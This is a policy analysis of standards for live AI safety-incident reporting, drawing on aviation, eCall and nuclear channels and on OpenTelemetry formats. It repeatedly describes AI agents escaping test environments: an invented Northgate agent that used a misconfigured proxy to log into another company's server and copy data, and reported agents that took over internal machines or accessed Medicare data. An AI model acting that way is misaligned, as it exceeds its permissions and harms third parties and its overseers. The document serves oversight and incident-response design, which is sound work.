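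A strict time limit might even make detection worse. If the clock starts when software flags an event, a developer can avoid late reports by making the software less sensitive. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem, in which some companies stop planning because the government forces them to carry out any safety plan they write but does not require them to write one. A standard that requires developers to report the events they detect therefore also needs to require them to look for events.

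### A plan for detection

Management-based regulation suits AI developers well because outsiders can't easily measure how much developers detect, and because their models, tools and monitoring differ and change quickly. A duty adapted from the meat rules would have required Northgate to list the points at which an agent could leave its test environment, including the proxy. For each point, the company would have had to say what counts as a breach, how and how often it checks for one, and who acts on the result.

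An inspector reading that plan would have seen that a program scanned the night's logs only in the morning, and could have asked why a company that ran agents all night accepted a seven-hour delay in learning about an escape. Northgate could have responded by scanning every ten minutes, blocking outgoing connections altogether or running its tests during the day, and the standard would not have had to specify which.

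Such a plan could also borrow aviation's requirement for independent checks. For instance, it might require someone outside the responsible team to review any decision to let a run continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff decided to do on 27 June. This rule would not specify any software, and it would address that failure of judgement more directly than another detector would, although the reviewer might have agreed with the staff.

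It is less clear whether requiring a plan would be enough. Massachusetts makes companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but it doesn't make them carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a study in which about 80% of surveyed facilities still carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of those projects saved money. AI developers have some similar incentives, since an agent loose in a developer's network can read the developer's own secrets. But better detection gives developers more embarrassing events to report, so I expect a planning duty would work poorly unless someone also checked that the developer followed its plan.

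Coglianese and Crum go further and argue that management-based rules are the most realistic way to prevent harm from general-purpose AI as a whole. They doubt that performance standards can do much, because such systems have too many uses for a regulator to define every bad outcome in advance and then monitor for it. This is a good argument against a performance-based rule for detection, but a much weaker one against a performance-based rule for delivery, because a report either arrives by its deadline or doesn't, whatever the AI system was doing.

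A fixed data model prescribes a method, because every developer must record the same information in the same fields. According to Coglianese and Lazer's theory, that is reasonable where the regulated activity is uniform and stable. Monitoring an AI agent meets neither condition, but recording a time, a network address and the name of the affected company comes fairly close to meeting both. A standard can therefore prescribe the message strictly while giving developers latitude in how they build the system that produces it, as long as the mandatory fields require only facts that any competent developer would have.

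A common reporting standard would also need a way to test compliance. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) distinguishes standards, which set requirements, from assessment procedures, which define how to verify them. It found that AI incident reporting in most jurisdictions had neither an agreed taxonomy nor systematic procedures. ETSI's format has since filled some of that gap for the message. Software can test whether a message conforms in a second, but assessing a detection plan requires someone who understands how agents escape and has time to read the evidence.

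A standard that needs assessors may not stay neutral between methods, however it is worded. Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms, particularly small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do. Governments and trade associations respond with voluntary codes of practice, which can in effect become the prescriptive standards the performance-based rule was supposed to replace. The same could happen with AI monitoring if assessors got used to one popular detector and began to question every plan without it. A developer with an unusual but better system would then have to argue its case at each assessment or buy the popular product.

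## How have other fields specified live safety channels?

A standard can also prescribe an implementation openly, by naming a technology that people expect to last. EU law did this for eCall, the emergency call that a car makes after a crash. The law specified a way of sending the message that works only over 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators are now switching off.

Regulators have also set up live channels for aircraft in distress and for nuclear power plants in an emergency. All three channels carry a defined message to a known recipient within minutes or hours, as a common channel for AI would have to. But they differ widely in which of the six parts they specify.

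### Aircraft in distress

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets the present rules for tracking aircraft. In *Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS) Provisions*, Nahmadov (2024), an ICAO deputy regional director, attributes these rules to the losses of Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, and Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared from radar in March 2014 shortly after taking off from Kuala Lumpur. ICAO adopted the rule on distress on 2 March 2016 (ICAO, 2020) and announced it on the second anniversary of MH370's disappearance (Aviation Today, 2016).

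Under the rule, a large aeroplane in distress must "autonomously transmit information from which a position can be determined" at least once a minute. Nahmadov's slides summarise this as "Information, not positions". According to the reference article *Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS)*, the aircraft can send either its latitude and longitude or a distinctive signal that a receiver can use to work out the place and time. The rule does not name a radio, satellite network or manufacturer.

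The one-minute interval is much stricter than the rule for normal flight over the oceans, where airlines must track their largest aircraft at least every 15 minutes if air traffic control doesn't already receive positions that often. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes but only eight in one minute, so the shorter interval shrinks the area that rescuers may have to search by a factor of 225. The aim is to locate an accident site to within six nautical miles, according to a companion article, *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)*.

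The tracking must also keep working through failures of the aircraft's electrical power, navigation and communication systems. A similar requirement would make sense for AI, because an agent that controls the machine running an alarm may be able to switch the alarm off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over machines inside the company's research network. A standard could require the alert to get through even when an agent controls the machine running the alarm, and let the developer decide how.

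ICAO leaves open much of what triggers a distress transmission. It defines an aircraft as in distress when its condition may lead to an accident if nobody corrects it. Possible signs include an unusual attitude or speed, an imminent collision with terrain and the loss of thrust on all engines, and the operator can define others. ICAO describes a tracking device in generic terms as equipment that detects a distress condition and transmits the information, so the detector is among the parts the industry may design.

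The airline must pass the position to the organisations its country designates. Reading coordinates over the telephone can cause copying errors, so the system includes a shared repository. When new information arrives, the repository e-mails the subscribers whose profiles match it, and they can then view or download the details. Since 28 November 2024, rescue coordination centres have had to subscribe and keep their contact details up to date in a shared directory.

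From 26 November 2026, countries must also have a contact point on duty 24 hours a day to receive and acknowledge alerts from satellite distress beacons. OpenAI had no such contact point to notify about the Medicare breach.

Leaving the technology open let some airlines comply cheaply. Aviation Today (2019) reported that some would only need to update how their existing flight-data software triggered a stream of distress data. The rule was still slow to take effect. Its start date was originally 1 January 2021, but is 1 January 2023 in a later ICAO guidance document and 1 January 2025 in the version adopted in July 2022. That version applies only to aeroplanes of more than 27,000 kg that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024, so an airliner delivered in 2020 can keep flying without the equipment.

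Even that cut-off needed explaining, because one country often certifies an aircraft for export before another certifies it for flight. ICAO's *ADS Guidance* works through nine scenarios to settle which certificate counts. It also urges governments to write the rule into their own law and tell ICAO where they depart from it. With so few aircraft covered for so short a time, there can't yet be much evidence of how well the operators' triggers work.

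### Cars after a crash

The idea for eCall came from a German youth science competition in 2001, according to the European Emergency Number Association's history, *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025). A car that detected a crash, for instance because an airbag had opened, would automatically call the emergency services. The European Commission took up the idea as part of a plan to halve road deaths between 2011 and 2020.

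The EU set requirements for the emergency call centres that receive eCall alerts before it required cars to send them. In 2012 the Commission adopted common specifications for the centres, and a 2014 decision required every member state to install equipment that met them. A 2015 law then required car makers to fit eCall in new types of car and light van from 31 March 2018, by which time the call centres were supposed to be ready.

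eCall starts when the car detects a crash or an occupant presses a button. The car then dials 112, the European emergency number, and sends a "minimum set of data" that includes its location and direction of travel. 3G4G Blog's *Next Generation eCall Finally Moves to 4G and 5G* (2026) explains that the original system sends the data through a modem during the voice call. A European standard, EN 15722, defines the data, so a call centre can read a message from any make of car.

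eCall's common format did not prevent false alarms. EENA counted 356,746 eCalls in 2024 across the 15 countries that supplied figures, and only 53,682, about 15%, concerned real emergencies. In Portugal 98.3% of 15,626 calls were false, while all 18 in Malta were real. Nick Reed, who wrote a British report on eCall, says accidental misuse often triggers false alerts (Highways News' *eCall praised for “untapped potential” amid concerns about false alarms*).

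Call centres respond by checking calls before they send help. This delays help for real crashes, and it works badly in the case eCall was designed for, when the people in the car can't speak. An AI channel with an automatic trigger could have the same problem. If 85% of the alerts to Harrow Freight's security desk were false, its staff would probably start phoning the sender before cancelling any passwords.

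The bigger problem is the transport, because mobile operators plan to phase out 2G and 3G in all EU member states between 2025 and 2030, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024). Unlike a modern telephone, a car whose eCall unit has only a 2G/3G modem can't move to 4G. The original rules required cars to use the older networks, as the Dutch report *Mogelijk gevolg van uitfasering 2G/3G-netwerken voor de effectiviteit van eCall* (2025) points out.

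The 2024 regulation requires new types of vehicle to support eCall over 4G and 5G from 1 January 2026, and extends the requirement to all new vehicles a year later. It replaces the standards for making the call and for testing the connection end to end, but keeps the same data standard. The EU could change how the message is sent without renegotiating the message itself because it had defined the two separately.

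The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.7.2025* (2025) relies on the same separation. Approval of an eCall system normally includes a full-scale crash test. Testers may now waive this test if a manufacturer changes only the communication part of an older approved system and the change doesn't affect the other parts.

That regulation is also meant to make the technical requirements and tests "technology neutral", but it names a standard for calls over 4G and 5G, so the same problem could return when those networks close. Naming a standard would be hard to avoid, because if every manufacturer chose its own way of calling, every call centre would need equipment for all of them.

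None of this helps cars already on the road. A study for the Commission estimates that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall if countries shut down their networks without coordination (the European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026)). 3G4G Blog reports that the Commission's research centre estimates 66.8 million cars will still have the older system at the end of 2027. Baldini, Brahmi and Carabin (2026) examine remedies such as software upgrades and separate devices that owners could add.

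The study for the Commission doesn't expect such devices before 2030, and recommends that each country keep at least one older network running until then. 5GAA (2024), an association of car and telecoms companies, had already said it was unrealistic to keep the old networks running longer, because operators need the radio spectrum for newer ones and suppliers will stop supporting the equipment. In June 2026, BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, was still urging operators to assess the risks before switching the old networks off.

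Losing eCall may cause relatively few deaths and serious injuries in any one country. Transport Analysis (2024), a Swedish government agency, estimates that a complete shutdown in 2028 would leave roughly 800,000 Swedish vehicles without working eCall, and that restoring eCall would prevent one to four deaths and 10 to 32 serious injuries by the end of 2032. But Sweden has little more than 1% of the vehicles at risk in the EU.

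Britain has the opposite problem, because its network is not yet ready for the system in some new cars. Vehicles registered since 1 September 2025 may have the newer system, but the government warns drivers not to rely on it before 31 March 2027, when it expects to finish upgrading the telecoms infrastructure (*Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026)). Until then, a car with the newer system can send a message that conforms to the standard but reaches no one.

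*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that early design choices can commit a technology to one path for a long time, using the history of the internet as its example. eCall's choice of transport was especially hard to undo because the modem is inside the car. An AI developer could switch to a new web address or message protocol with a software update, so a poor choice of transport would be much easier to correct. A standard for AI should still define the message separately from the transport, since changing what a field means would disrupt every sender and recipient at once.

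### Nuclear plants in an emergency

When a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident on 28 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could get data from the plant only over a voice line. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System*, the current guide to the system that replaced the voice line, says that reading numbers over the line took too long, produced too many errors and wasted experts' time. A wrong number could lead them to investigate a problem that didn't exist.

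Before designing a replacement, the NRC had to decide what its role in an accident should be. It decided that its main role was to monitor the plant's operator and make sure the operator gave the right advice about protecting people outside the plant. This role determined which data the NRC needed: the condition of the reactor core and its cooling, the condition of the containment building, how much radioactivity was escaping and where the weather would carry it. The resulting list has 23 entries for one common type of reactor and 30 for another. It includes wind direction, which operators hardly need to run a reactor, because the NRC had to check the advice about protecting people downwind.

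The first version came into use in 1991 and 1992. Participation was voluntary at first (Jolicoeur, 1991), but federal rules now require every operating nuclear power plant to take part.

A plant must open the link as soon as possible after declaring an emergency at "Alert" level or higher, and within one hour. The NRC's computers can't open it. Once the plant's computer has identified itself and the NRC's computer has accepted the request, the plant sends its readings every 15 seconds. Each reading consists of an identifier, a value and a quality code, which can mark the value as good, suspect or missing. If the NRC's computer doesn't respond, the plant's computer retries every minute, and after five minutes plant staff contact the NRC themselves.

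The plant's data stream, which updates every 15 seconds, begins only after a person decides that the situation is an Alert. If the staff are slow to decide, the data arrive late however good the link is. The plant doesn't have to send readings from before the link opened, and its staff explain over a voice line how the emergency began. The NRC encourages plants to transmit all the time, which would spare them from opening the link during an emergency.

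A declaration would suit AI because developers with quite different detectors could all use it. In the invented case, the engineer who confirmed at 11:05 that the agent had entered a real company's server would declare an event, and Northgate would have until 12:05 to open the channel. But staff may misjudge an event, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, when a channel that opened only after they declared one would have carried nothing.

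The NRC specifies the order of the message's parts, the characters that separate them and the checksum the receiving computer uses to detect errors. It also supplies the equipment that secures the connection, but not the software that collects and sends the readings. Most plants use a product from the company that made the NRC's own software, a few use other vendors' products, and some have written their own. This is good evidence that a regulator can specify a message format exactly without prescribing the software that produces it.

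A water level of zero can mean different things at two plants, because one may measure from the top of the nuclear fuel and the other from the bottom of a tank. The NRC therefore keeps a library that records, for each reading from each plant, what it describes, its units and, for levels, the physical point that zero represents. This lets plants with different instruments share one format. Plants can also propose extra readings they consider useful.

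Plants must also notify the NRC at least 30 days before making hardware or software changes that could affect the link, which the plants and the NRC currently test every quarter. If the link might connect to a plant's safety systems, the plant must isolate those systems so that a reporting fault can't interfere with the reactor. An AI developer would need a similar barrier, since a live feed from its monitoring software would give attackers another way into its systems.

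### Where the three channels differ

| | Aircraft distress tracking | eCall | Emergency Response Data System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Loss of flights AF447 and MH370 | EU plan to halve road deaths | Three Mile Island accident |
| Trigger | Equipment detects distress | Car detects a crash, or someone presses a button | Plant declares an Alert or higher |
| Message | Position, or information that yields one | Minimum set of data, with a voice call | Listed readings, with quality codes |
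| Time limit | At least once a minute while in distress | Call follows the crash automatically | Link open within one hour, then data every 15 seconds |
| Transport | Open | 112 call, first over 2G/3G and now over 4G/5G | Internet link through NRC equipment |
| Recipient | Airline, then rescue centres | Emergency call centre | NRC, and nearby states on request |
| Left open | Equipment, type of signal, much of the trigger | Design of the car around the eCall unit | Plant's own software, extra readings |

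Aviation standards can leave the choice of transmission technology open because the aircraft's signal goes to the airline, not directly to the rescuers. The airline has to turn that signal into a position and make it available in a form that a rescue centre can use. An eCall goes straight from the car to the call centre, and a plant's readings go straight to the NRC's computers, so both ends must use the same technology.

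An AI developer could take the airline's role, converting whatever records its agents and monitoring tools produce into the common message before sending it. The standard would then apply where information leaves the company. The weakness is that the developer decides what to convert, whereas a crashed car places its call automatically.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

In all three fields, a machine needs official approval before it goes into service, so the authorities can insist on a working channel first. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of car in the EU without approval, an airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness and a reactor needs a licence. For cars, testing one design covers every vehicle built to it. Having few senders could explain the success of the nuclear system, whose guide lists codes for 94 reactors and asks each plant for a named contact, but eCall has tens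 of millions of senders.

AI has few senders in one sense, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. All four of the 2026 incidents discussed earlier came from internal tests at three of these companies. But anyone can download an openly released model, connect it to tools and run an agent, generally without approval. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain, and compare this with agricultural pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute reports.

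A live channel could begin with the few large developers and leave everyone else to slower routes, but it would need a threshold for who counts as large. Aviation uses take-off mass, which is easy to measure and doesn't go out of date. For AI, the candidates include the computing power used to train a model and its number of users, and both may become poor guides to risk as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to provide for replacing the measure as well as the cutoff value.

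The channels also rely on data whose meaning people can agree on. AI has some data of this kind, such as login times, server addresses and account names, which are at least as definite as a reactor's water level. A data library like the NRC's could deal with differences between developers' logs, for instance by recording whether a company's timestamps mark when the agent issued a command or when the command took effect.

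AI lacks a physical sign that something has gone wrong. A total loss of thrust is dangerous whatever the pilot or the airline intended, but an agent that logs in to a server with somebody else's password may be doing what the server's owner hired it to do, since companies pay for such security tests. The login at Harrow Freight was a safety event only because nobody had permitted it, which no sensor can detect. The developer would have to list in advance which systems each agent may enter, so that its software could compare every connection with that list. This is feasible for a test with a short list of allowed addresses, but much harder for an agent asked to research a topic anywhere on the web, as in the Medicare case.

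A related condition is that the senders already had instruments. The nuclear system draws on data that the plants' computers were already collecting, eCall could use the sensors that trigger airbags, and some airlines had software that needed only an update. The regulators mostly added a connection to existing measurements. AI developers have logs, but their detectors are less dependable. In the Hugging Face case, a faster connection would not have shortened the delay in detection.

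The last condition is a known recipient that can act on the report. A rescue centre can send a search aircraft, and an emergency call centre can send an ambulance. For AI, the developer running a rogue agent is usually best able to stop it, and the company whose systems it entered is best able to repair the damage, while a public authority can do neither directly.

The NRC is in a similar position, because the plant's own staff control the reactor. Reporting to it is still useful, because it can check the operator's advice, support the plant with technical analysis and keep other agencies informed. According to the NRC, the great majority of plants' event reports don't require it to activate its emergency response. An AI authority could do comparable work if it had staff on duty who understood the reports and a list of the people to warn.

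The NRC decided on its role before it decided what data to ask for, and an AI authority would have to do the same, because different roles need different data. In the Northgate case, an authority that wanted to warn other developers would need to know which proxy the agent had used and how it had got through. To check whether Northgate had contained the event, it would instead ask how many runs were still active and which passwords still worked.

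## Can existing telemetry formats carry AI safety events without dictating system design?

Whatever role an AI authority chose, it would have to get most of the facts it asked for from records that developers' software already makes. Many companies make such records with OpenTelemetry, a free set of tools and formats that InfoQ (2026) describes as "becoming a common standard" for telemetry. A developer that could report safety events the same way would have little new to build. But OpenTelemetry's fields for AI describe the kind of agent that companies build today, and a law that copied them would favour that design.

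### How OpenTelemetry works

The process starts with instrumentation, the code that makes a program record its own activity. Programmers can write this code themselves or add a ready-made library. One line of Python is enough to start recording a program's calls to OpenAI's models, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database company Greptime.

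The basic record is a span, which describes one operation and has a name, a start time and a duration. Spans can sit inside other spans, and all the spans from one task share an identifier, which lets software reassemble them into a trace. In the invented case, part of Northgate's trace might look like this, with notes on the right:

```
invoke_agent repair-agent
├── chat northgate-model      model asks to run a command
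├── execute_tool shell        02:14, connects through the proxy
├── chat northgate-model      model reads the result
└── execute_tool shell        02:16, logs in to an outside server
```

Each span has attributes, which are named values such as the model's name. OpenTelemetry also has events, which record that something happened at a particular moment. An OpenTelemetry event may be routine, unlike a safety event.

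The program usually sends its records to the Collector, a separate program that processes them, for example by deleting passwords or discarding routine records, and then passes them on. According to OpenTelemetry, companies can also write their own exporters, the components that send records to a destination. Northgate could write one that sends selected records to a public authority.

OpenTelemetry leaves storage and analysis of the records to a separate product, which each company chooses. It works with many such products, which is why the project describes it as "vendor- and tool-agnostic". A neutral reporting standard needs the same separation between the format and the software that reads it.

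However, sending records in the same way doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry and still disagree about what a model call means. One team might record the model's name under "model" and the other under "engine". OpenTelemetry addresses this with semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed names and meanings.

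### What the AI conventions record

In April 2024, OpenTelemetry set up a group to write conventions for generative AI. The group first covered calls to language models and later added agents, tools and evaluations.

For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two attributes in every case: the type of operation, such as "chat", and the provider of the model. Some others are required only if the information exists. Many more are recommended, including the amount of text the model read and wrote. Recording the text itself is opt-in because it is likely to contain personal or other sensitive information.

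OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent, with the agent's name, identifier and version. Tool calls have their own operation, "execute_tool". OpenTelemetry also has an event for evaluation results, which holds a score and a label, such as 0.85 and "relevant" in Greptime's example. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry gives evaluators a standard way to record their scores but doesn't perform the evaluation. A developer could use this event for the verdict of any safety detector that produces a score or a label.

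These conventions would give Northgate a good account of the order of events, but the most important fact could still be missing, because the mandatory attributes would look the same for the login to Harrow Freight as for a harmless command. The command itself belongs in an attribute for the tool call's arguments, which software records only when privacy policies permit, according to Greptime. A model call can also have a "server.address" attribute, but that is the address of the server running the model. None of the attributes for a model call shows whom the agent affected or whether they had agreed to it.

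The conventions can connect records from two organisations. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links models to other software. If the agent and the tool's server both pass on the trace identifier, the server's span appears inside the agent's trace. This would have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI match their evidence, but an agent that breaks in with somebody else's password is unlikely to send a trace identifier.

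### How a field name changes

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the AI conventions' status as "Development", which means that they may still change. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository so that they could develop independently. Wang reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, a practitioner's post on monitoring agents, still described the conventions as in development on 8 October, and no official release appears to have followed by December.

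Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced "gen_ai.system", the attribute that recorded the model's provider, with "gen_ai.provider.name". It also replaced the separate event for each chat message with attributes that hold the whole conversation, because long conversations had produced too many events to search easily.

A program that looks for the old name won't find data recorded under the new one. OpenTelemetry therefore advises the makers of existing instrumentation to keep sending the old version by default and to provide a setting, "OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN", that lets users switch to the latest version. As a result, two programs that follow this advice can make the same call and record the provider under different names.

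Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on one name may silently lose data when an update changes that name. This is a nuisance for most companies, but it would be a bigger problem for an authority. The number of events it counted for a developer could fall after a software update, and officials might think that the developer's agents had become safer.

A law that named "gen_ai.system" as a mandatory field would have been out of date from version 1.37. If the law instead required the latest version, the legal duty would change with every release, and a developer could break the law by not updating its software. Requiring one numbered version would be more predictable. Analysis products already do something similar, such as Honeycomb's, which supports version 1.40.0, according to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*. But the law would then need regular amendment to avoid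 the problem with the eCall rules, which tied cars to 2G and 3G.

It would be safer for the law to list in ordinary words the facts that developers must report, and to leave the field names to a technical annex that the regulator could update without a new law. Each message would state which version it used, and recipients would accept the old and new versions for a fixed period. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for a module of the website software Drupal, would similarly have the module send both the old and new field names until a later release dropped the old ones.

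Part of the conformance test already exists. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes using a tool called Weaver to check whether a program's telemetry follows the conventions. Such a check can catch an outdated field name, but it can't establish that the field's value is true.

Accuracy matters more in a legal report than in a dashboard. OpenTelemetry's rules call for software to record the provider's name based on the information available to it, and they allow for the model actually coming from another company. An engineer looking for a slow connection can tolerate that error, but a legal report with the wrong name could start an investigation of an uninvolved company.

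Greptime argues that the conventions' core concepts have settled and calls building on them "a reasonable bet". That is probably right for a company, which can update its dashboards if a name changes. The bet is riskier for a legislature, which can't amend a law every time OpenTelemetry publishes a release.

### Two formats made for safety messages

A reporting standard could instead start from a format designed for safety. Two small projects have each published their own specification for such a format, but neither lists any adopters in its overview. The formats are most useful here as examples of how design assumptions get into a format.

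The Open Safety Signal Protocol, or OSSP, uses CloudEvents, a format for describing events of any kind. A CloudEvents message wraps its contents in an envelope that holds an identifier, the source, the type of event, the time and a link to a description of the fields in the contents. The envelope doesn't depend on how an AI system works, and a parcel company could use the same one to announce a delivery.

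OSSP's assumptions are in the contents. It defines six types of event:

- action by a guardrail (software that blocks or changes what a model does)
- a decline in a model's performance
- a change in a model's stage of deployment
- an attempt to abuse the model
- a policy violation
- access to a dataset

The Northgate login fits none of these well. The abuse type covers people who attack a model, but Northgate's agent attacked somebody else. The guardrail type is for events in which a guardrail acted, and none did. The policy violation type comes closest, but its key fields are the policy, the kind of violation, the decision and the approver, with none for the affected company.

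OSSP also requires each event to identify the model. Northgate could do that easily, but a developer whose agent passes work between four models would have to choose one or name the whole system, which the recipient might not understand.

At OSSP's basic conformance level, a developer sends valid messages by web request. The higher level adds a conversion to OpenTelemetry's log format. A developer could therefore use a safety format and keep its existing monitoring.

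Anulum's *Director Safety Telemetry v1* is built around a more specific system design. Every event must identify the "hook" (the point in the software where a check ran) and include the check's score, a threshold and the decision. In Anulum's example, a check stops a model's output because the coherence score is 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5.

Northgate's overnight scan only checks whether each address is on a list, so Northgate would have to invent a score and a threshold to send a valid event. The format also forbids extra fields at the top level, so Northgate would have to put the affected company's name in a general section for miscellaneous attributes.

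A reporting standard could copy some features of Director Safety Telemetry. It requires recipients to preserve the version label when they forward an event, which would help with changing names. It also requires senders to keep prompts, passwords and private documents out of the message and refer to evidence by an identifier.

### The Northgate event as a message

Here is the alert that Northgate might have sent to Harrow Freight, with an invented date. The last four fields illustrate the problem, and a good standard would not require them.

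```
{
  "message_version": "1",
  "report_id": "northgate-001",
  "sender": "Northgate",
  "sent_at": "2026-11-10T12:10:00Z",
  "event_at": "2026-11-10T02:16:00Z",
  "detected_at": "2026-11-10T09:30:00Z",
  "affected_party": "Harrow Freight",
  "affected_system": "files.harrowfreight.example",
  "actions": ["logged in without permission", "copied data"],
  "route": "misconfigured proxy in test network",
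  "system_stopped": "yes",
  "access_closed": "not known",

  "tool_call": "shell, call 212",
  "guardrail_id": "not applicable",
  "classifier_score": "not applicable",
  "reasoning_trace": "held by sender"
}
```

The first three fields let the recipient read the message, refer to it and check who sent it. The "Z" at the end of each time stands for UTC, which avoids the kind of time-zone confusion that produced the 84-day figure in the Medicare case. The three times separate detection delay from notification delay. For this to work, the standard would have to define "detected_at" as the time any person or program first marked the event, so that Northgate could not enter 11:05.

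Harrow Freight can learn where to look from the affected party and system, and what to look for from the actions. The route would help other developers check their own test networks. Northgate might leave it out of the copy for Harrow Freight, which doesn't need it to secure its server.

Containment needs two fields because Northgate knows that it has stopped its agents, but not whether the password they used still works. Harrow Freight has to find that out and cancel the password. A single field marked "contained" would have let Northgate imply that the danger was over.

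The last four fields depend on how Northgate built its system. The company has a record of the tool call because its model acts through a harness. A list of addresses caught the agent, so the company has no guardrail identifier or classifier score (a program's estimate of how likely something is to belong to a category, such as dangerous commands). It has a reasoning trace, the recorded text its model wrote while deciding what to do, only because this model reasons in readable words.

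### A test of neutrality

A simple question can separate the two groups of fields: could a system built quite differently fill the field truthfully?

A second hypothetical developer, Eastmoor, has an agent that enters the same server on the same night. The agent operates a computer through its screen, moving the pointer and pressing keys. It chooses each action by calculations that nobody can read as text. Eastmoor's only monitoring is a log of network connections, which an employee checks each morning.

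| Field | Could Eastmoor fill it truthfully? | Sensible status |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Yes, from the network log and the employee's notes | Mandatory |
| Affected party and system | Yes, by tracing the address | Mandatory |
| Actions | Partly, since the log shows the connection but perhaps not the copied file | Mandatory, with "not known" allowed |
| Route | Yes, once the company has found it | Mandatory, with "not known" allowed |
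| System stopped | Yes | Mandatory |
| Access closed | Only with Harrow Freight's help | Mandatory, with "not known" allowed |
| Tool call | No, the agent made only clicks and key presses | Optional |
| Guardrail identifier | No, there is no guardrail | Optional |
| Classifier score | No, an employee noticed the connection | Optional |
| Reasoning trace | No, there is nothing readable | Optional |

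The word "truthfully" matters because Eastmoor could otherwise satisfy a checking program by entering a classifier score of 1.0, on the grounds that its employee was certain. The recipient might then compare that number with real scores from other developers. OpenTelemetry has a sensible rule for a similar case, according to Greptime, which is that software should leave out the count of tokens (pieces of text) a model processed if it can't easily obtain it, instead of guessing.

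The fields' permitted values need testing too. "Actions" is neutral in the message above because its values describe what happened to Harrow Freight's server. If the choices were "shell command", "web request" and "database query", Eastmoor would have to pick one that didn't describe its agent. The values are therefore better defined by effects outside the developer's system, which Harrow Freight can also check against its own records.

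OpenTelemetry's experience partly supports the test. Its list for a model call has 28 attributes, of which 25 are specific to generative AI and still in development. The three stable ones are the error type and the server's address and port, which almost any software could supply. These general attributes are older, which explains part of the difference. But the AI conventions have also changed as designs changed. For example, version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning. A legal standard that made such fields mandatory would be just as hard to keep up to date.

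The test is limited because its result depends on which other systems people think of, and a committee of companies that all build language-model agents might never think of Eastmoor. One remedy is to stage an event and ask developers with dissimilar systems to report it before making a field mandatory. If several can't complete the field without inventing something, it should stay optional.

A mandatory field can also pass the test and still require the developer to do some monitoring. If Eastmoor kept no network log, it couldn't identify the affected server. That would be a monitoring failure, because either company could keep such a log whatever kind of model it ran.

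Optional fields leave room for evasion, but it would help to adopt OpenTelemetry's middle category of fields that are mandatory if the information exists. Northgate would have to disclose that it holds a reasoning trace, while Eastmoor could truthfully enter "not applicable". The standard would also need separate values for "not known" and "withheld", much like the nuclear system's quality codes. Otherwise a recipient couldn't tell whether information was missing because of a different design, an unfinished investigation or a refusal.

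This rule could discourage developers from creating records, because a company without a reasoning trace has nothing to declare. The effect should be small if reports only have to state whether the record exists, but it would be much larger if every report had to include the full trace.

A harder objection is that the neutral fields leave out what is distinctive about AI. Apart from the sender's name, the mandatory part of Northgate's message could almost describe a human intruder. That is enough for Harrow Freight, because it needs to cancel the password whoever used it. But an authority that wants to know why agents keep leaving their test environments needs the agents' commands and, where it exists, their reasoning, which it would have to get from the developer's logs.

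### Keeping logs and sending events

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate logging duty. Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, those systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article specifies what the logs must make possible and leaves the choice of logging software to the developer. It probably wouldn't have covered Northgate's test, since the high-risk category mainly concerns uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

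ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logging, covers "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. An information model is similar to a data model and sets out what the records contain. The draft is meant for use with a risk management system, which suggests a management-based approach to choosing which events to log.

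The European standards bodies are drafting a companion, EN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international document supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If a developer follows a European standard of this kind, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The developer can still comply another way, as an aircraft manufacturer can with DO-178C.

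Neither document was final when Smith wrote in June. National bodies had voted on an earlier version of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed the standard as a final draft in September. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the European draft, came out on 28 May. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 may take longer. In January, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave its publication date as 14 June 2027.

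Even a finished logging standard wouldn't create a channel for reporting safety events to outsiders. Developers log in detail before anyone knows which entries will matter, and the logs can stay inside the company. A safety message is a short report that the developer sends to an outsider after a person or program has decided that something important happened. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records of the access went unnoticed for up to eight weeks before anyone made that decision.

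The Collector wouldn't close this gap by itself. It can forward any record that matches a rule, but someone has to write the rule, and that is hard to do when the agent can search the whole web.

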